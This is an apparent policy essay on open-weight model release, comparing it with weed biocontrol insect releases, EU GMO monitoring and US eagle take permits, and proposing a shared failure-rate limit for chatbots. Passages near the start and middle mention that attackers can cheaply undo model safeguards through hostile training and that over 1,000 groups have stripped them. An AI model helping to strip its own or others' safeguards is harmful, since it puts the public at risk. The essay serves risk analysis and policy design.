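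A hosted trial can't show how the model will behave once someone removes its safeguards, so the developer has to remove them and test the resulting model. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported training it to be harmful as a pre-release test. They also warn that an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to undo even a defense that withstands thousands of steps of hostile training.

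Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is more promising, because it is harder to teach a model a whole scientific field than to undo its habit of refusing. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, the filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the model. The model knew little about biological threats, but it could still answer questions about them when someone gave it a relevant textbook or paper.

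### The case for releasing weights

Delaying an open release also delays its benefits. Casper and colleagues note that the release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, let independent researchers study the safety of a system close to the most advanced ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) adds that developers of closed models often adopt safety methods from open ones. A hospital that runs its own copy can keep patients' data in the building. It also benefits from the release being permanent, because it can keep using the version it has tested without a provider changing it.

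Withholding one model may also achieve little if a similar one is already public. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes how closed models pulled ahead of DeepSeek's R1 in 2025, until an update brought R1 close to them again. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* put the gap between open and closed models at less than a year. A developer should therefore ask how much its model adds to what people can already download. It should compare against a fixed baseline, as with updates to a hosted model.

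Monitoring today's hosted models can also show which harms to expect from open models of similar ability a year later, giving regulators and open-weight developers some time to prepare.

For most models, the benefits of publishing the weights probably outweigh the risks. The argument for waiting is strongest when a model might help someone kill large numbers of people, because a developer who waits can still publish later but can't recall the weights once they are public.

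### Rules for releasing organisms

An open-weight model is more like an insect that ecologists release to control a weed than like a dam, whose operator can change the water releases every year. Once the insect is established, nobody can recall it, and it may spread into neighboring countries. New Zealand's Supreme Court asked whether people could remedy a harm before it became irreversible. After such a release they often can't, so most of the safety work has to come before it.

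Before a release, researchers keep the insect in quarantine and offer it different plants to see which ones it will eat and breed on. These host-range tests have improved greatly. Until 1960, researchers either did no tests or checked mainly that the insect would leave crops alone. They then began testing insects on relatives of the target weed, though usually ones from the insect's home region. They have increasingly included plants native to the planned release area only since about 1990.

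*How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?* (Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer, 2019) reviewed all 457 species, mostly insects, that people had deliberately released against weeds by 2008.

| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Species that attacked native or useful plants | 60 (13.1%) |
| Among species first released by 1960 | 18.2% |
| Among species first released from 1991 to 2008 | 9.9% |
| Attacks that researchers predicted or could have predicted | About half |
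| Unpredicted attacks on plants that nobody had tested | 93.5% |
| Attacks on plants that tests had wrongly cleared | 4 |

The decline falls just short of statistical significance, and recent releases have had less time to do harm. But lasting damage seems to have become rarer. Of the species released from 1991 to 2008, only two could sustain themselves on a plant they were not meant to attack.

Researchers' tests on plants were almost always right, and the surprises came from plants they had not tested. For an open-weight model, this suggests that developers should put more effort into listing possible misuses, not only into testing the familiar ones more precisely. About half of the attacks on plants were foreseeable, so better tests would have prevented those only if the people approving releases had also been willing to refuse.

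Strict tests can overstate risk. An insect with nothing else to eat in a laboratory may attack plants it would ignore in the field, and Landcare Research's *New insights into predicting non-target impacts* warns that researchers may reject safe species as a result. Likewise, a test in which experts spend weeks making an AI model dangerous could block its release even if few people would ever misuse it.

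Monitoring after release has been much weaker. Some attacks go unrecorded, so the 13.1 percent figure is probably too low. Hinz and colleagues call for more monitoring, and *Successes We May Not Have Had* recommends making formal monitoring a condition of US release permits. Researchers also often can't tell whether a release did any good. Chicago Botanic Garden's *How Often Do Biocontrol Agents Get the Job Done?* reports that most of 425 studies were not designed to show the effect on the weed's population growth.

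The European Union's rules for genetically modified organisms put more weight on monitoring. Under a 2001 directive, developers are meant to move from the laboratory to small field trials and then to wider release, taking each step only if the results of the previous one support it. A company that sells the organism must then do two kinds of monitoring. Case-specific monitoring checks the predictions in the risk assessment, for example that pests will not become resistant to insect-killing maize. General surveillance looks for harm that nobody predicted, partly by sending questionnaires to farmers. Approval lasts at most ten years at a time.

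The results have been reassuring but not conclusive. The European Food Safety Authority reviews the yearly reports on MON 810, an insect-resistant maize grown mainly in Spain. It has found no evidence of harm to people or the environment but has repeatedly criticized the monitoring methods, including the farmer surveys.

An AI developer could divide its monitoring the same way. Triggers like the one for suicide conversations are case-specific monitoring, and an open channel for reporting unexpected harm is general surveillance. But the maize is more like a hosted model than an open-weight one. It seldom survives without farmers, so the authorities could largely end its spread by stopping the sale of seed.

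### Where the comparison with organisms fails

Unlike an insect, a model spreads only when people copy it, so websites and governments have some influence over its spread that they don't have over an insect's. But a file can cross the world in minutes and doesn't depend on the climate, and quarantine officers can't inspect it at a port.

People also modify models on purpose. 10a Labs found more than 1,000 people or groups who had removed safeguards from AI models, whereas nobody is known to be breeding weed-eating beetles to attack crops. A host-range test, which checks which plants an insect will eat, can be reliable because the insect's diet is fairly stable, but a developer's safety test covers only the version of the model it tested, and someone else may change that model the next day.

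People stop using older models, which may limit the harm. Lambert and Brand found that Meta's Llama models fell from 37 percent of the open-model text on OpenRouter, a service that runs many companies' models, to zero within a year. The data cover only the ten most popular open models each month. Llama was still the basis for 11 percent of new modified models. Ordinary users switch when something better appears, but the remaining users of an old model may include people who want it because it lacks newer safeguards, as with Stable Diffusion.

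### When every project is below its limit

Even if each deployment stays below its threshold, together they may do unacceptable harm. If a hundred wind farms are each allowed to kill two eagles a year, they can kill 200 without anyone breaking a rule. US regulators address this in eagle permitting by adding up the deaths that all the projects around a local population may cause.

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Eagle Conservation Plan Guidance* (2013) defined a local population as the eagles within 43 miles of a project for bald eagles and 140 miles for golden eagles, based on how far young birds typically settle from the nest where they hatched. The agency's *2024 Eagle Take Permit Rulemaking* sets the current take limits at 9 percent of the local population for bald eagles (5 percent in the Southwest) and 7 percent for golden eagles. The agency recently raised the limits from 6 percent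 for bald eagles and 5 percent for golden eagles after updating its population estimates.

Suppose 1,000 golden eagles live around a proposed wind farm, so the limit is 70 deaths a year. Five existing farms have permits that together cover 60. If the new farm would kill an estimated 12 a year, the total would be 72, and the agency would refuse the permit unless further analysis showed that the population could bear it. The new farm could therefore be refused because it applied last, even if it is no more dangerous than the other five.

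A second limit covers each large region. For golden eagles this limit is zero, so companies must offset new deaths by preventing 1.2 deaths elsewhere for each eagle they kill. They usually do this by making power poles safer, because eagles often die of electrocution.

In 2024 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service stopped stating a limit on eagle deaths in each permit, so a company no longer breaks its permit by exceeding one. *Permits for Incidental Take of Eagles and Eagle Nests* (2024) explains that the agency now estimates deaths itself and tracks the regional and local totals. The agency also created a simpler "general permit" for wind farms in low-risk areas. If staff find the carcasses of three eagles of one species during the five-year permit, the company must notify the agency and carry out an adaptive management plan. If they find a fourth, the company must do both again, and the farm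 can't get another general permit.

The trigger is simple to follow, but deaths can easily go uncounted because the permits rely on maintenance staff to look for dead eagles during their normal work. If a farm killed two golden eagles a year and staff found one in five, they would have only a 14 percent chance of finding four or more in five years. The agency acknowledges that the number of deaths could be much higher than the number found.

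The larger weakness is that many wind farms have no permit. They don't need one to operate, although killing an eagle without one is illegal. By February 2024 the agency had issued only 42 long-term permits for killing or injuring eagles, and it said companies were still building and running risky projects without them. Gedir et al. (2025) estimate that turbines in the western United States killed about 110 golden eagles in 2013 and 270 in 2024. The plausible range for 2024 is 72 to 877, so even the total that the limits are meant to control is very uncertain.

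The system also depends on the government's willingness to run it. The National Law Review's *What to Watch for in 2026* (2026) reports that the agency issued no general permits to wind farms from early January 2025 to mid-January 2026, after the new administration moved against wind power. It then issued 34 in two weeks. Wind companies say that during the pause the agency took action against farms that had tried and failed to get permits. Existing turbines continued to run, but the pause kept unpermitted farms out of a system that would have required them to report deaths and compensate for them.

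### A shared limit for AI

Harm from AI can add up in the same way. Suppose ten providers' assistants each fail suicidal users in 800 conversations over four weeks. If each provider's threshold is 1,000, as in the hypothetical trigger, none of them has to act, even though the total is 8,000.

A regulator could set a shared limit, but would first need every provider to use the same definition of failure, correct for missed cases and report the number of at-risk conversations as well as failures. An outside body would have to check the figures, add them up and estimate the harm from providers that don't report and from open-weight models, the equivalent of wind farms without permits. One check would be to survey the public or collect hospital data, regardless of which model people used, much as biologists count living eagles as well as carcasses.

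The regulator would then have to decide who must improve. Treating the latest applicant most strictly, as the eagle rules do, would protect large AI companies from new competitors, even safer ones. It would be fairer to turn the shared limit into a failure rate that applies to everyone:

$$r_{\max} = \frac{L}{N}$$

$L$ is the largest acceptable number of failures, and $N$ is the number of at-risk conversations across all providers. If the ten providers together have 400,000 such conversations in four weeks and the limit is 6,000 failures, each must keep its failure rate at or below 1.5 percent, down from the current average of 2 percent. A new company could enter the market by meeting the same standard. If the number of at-risk conversations doubled, the permitted rate would fall to 0.75 percent, so growth would not raise the total number of failures.

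Compensation would be much harder to accept for a user's death than for an eagle's. A chatbot provider can't make up for the death by paying for a crisis line, however many lives it saves, the way a power company can make up for killing one eagle by saving another. A shared limit should therefore only set the point at which every company has to improve, and should not permit any company to cause the harm below it.

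The response must also reach services that are already running. If the Fish and Wildlife Service concludes that general permits are harming eagle populations, it can stop issuing them, but existing permits normally remain valid until they expire, up to five years later. At the rate in the chatbot example, a five-year delay would allow more than 300,000 cases.
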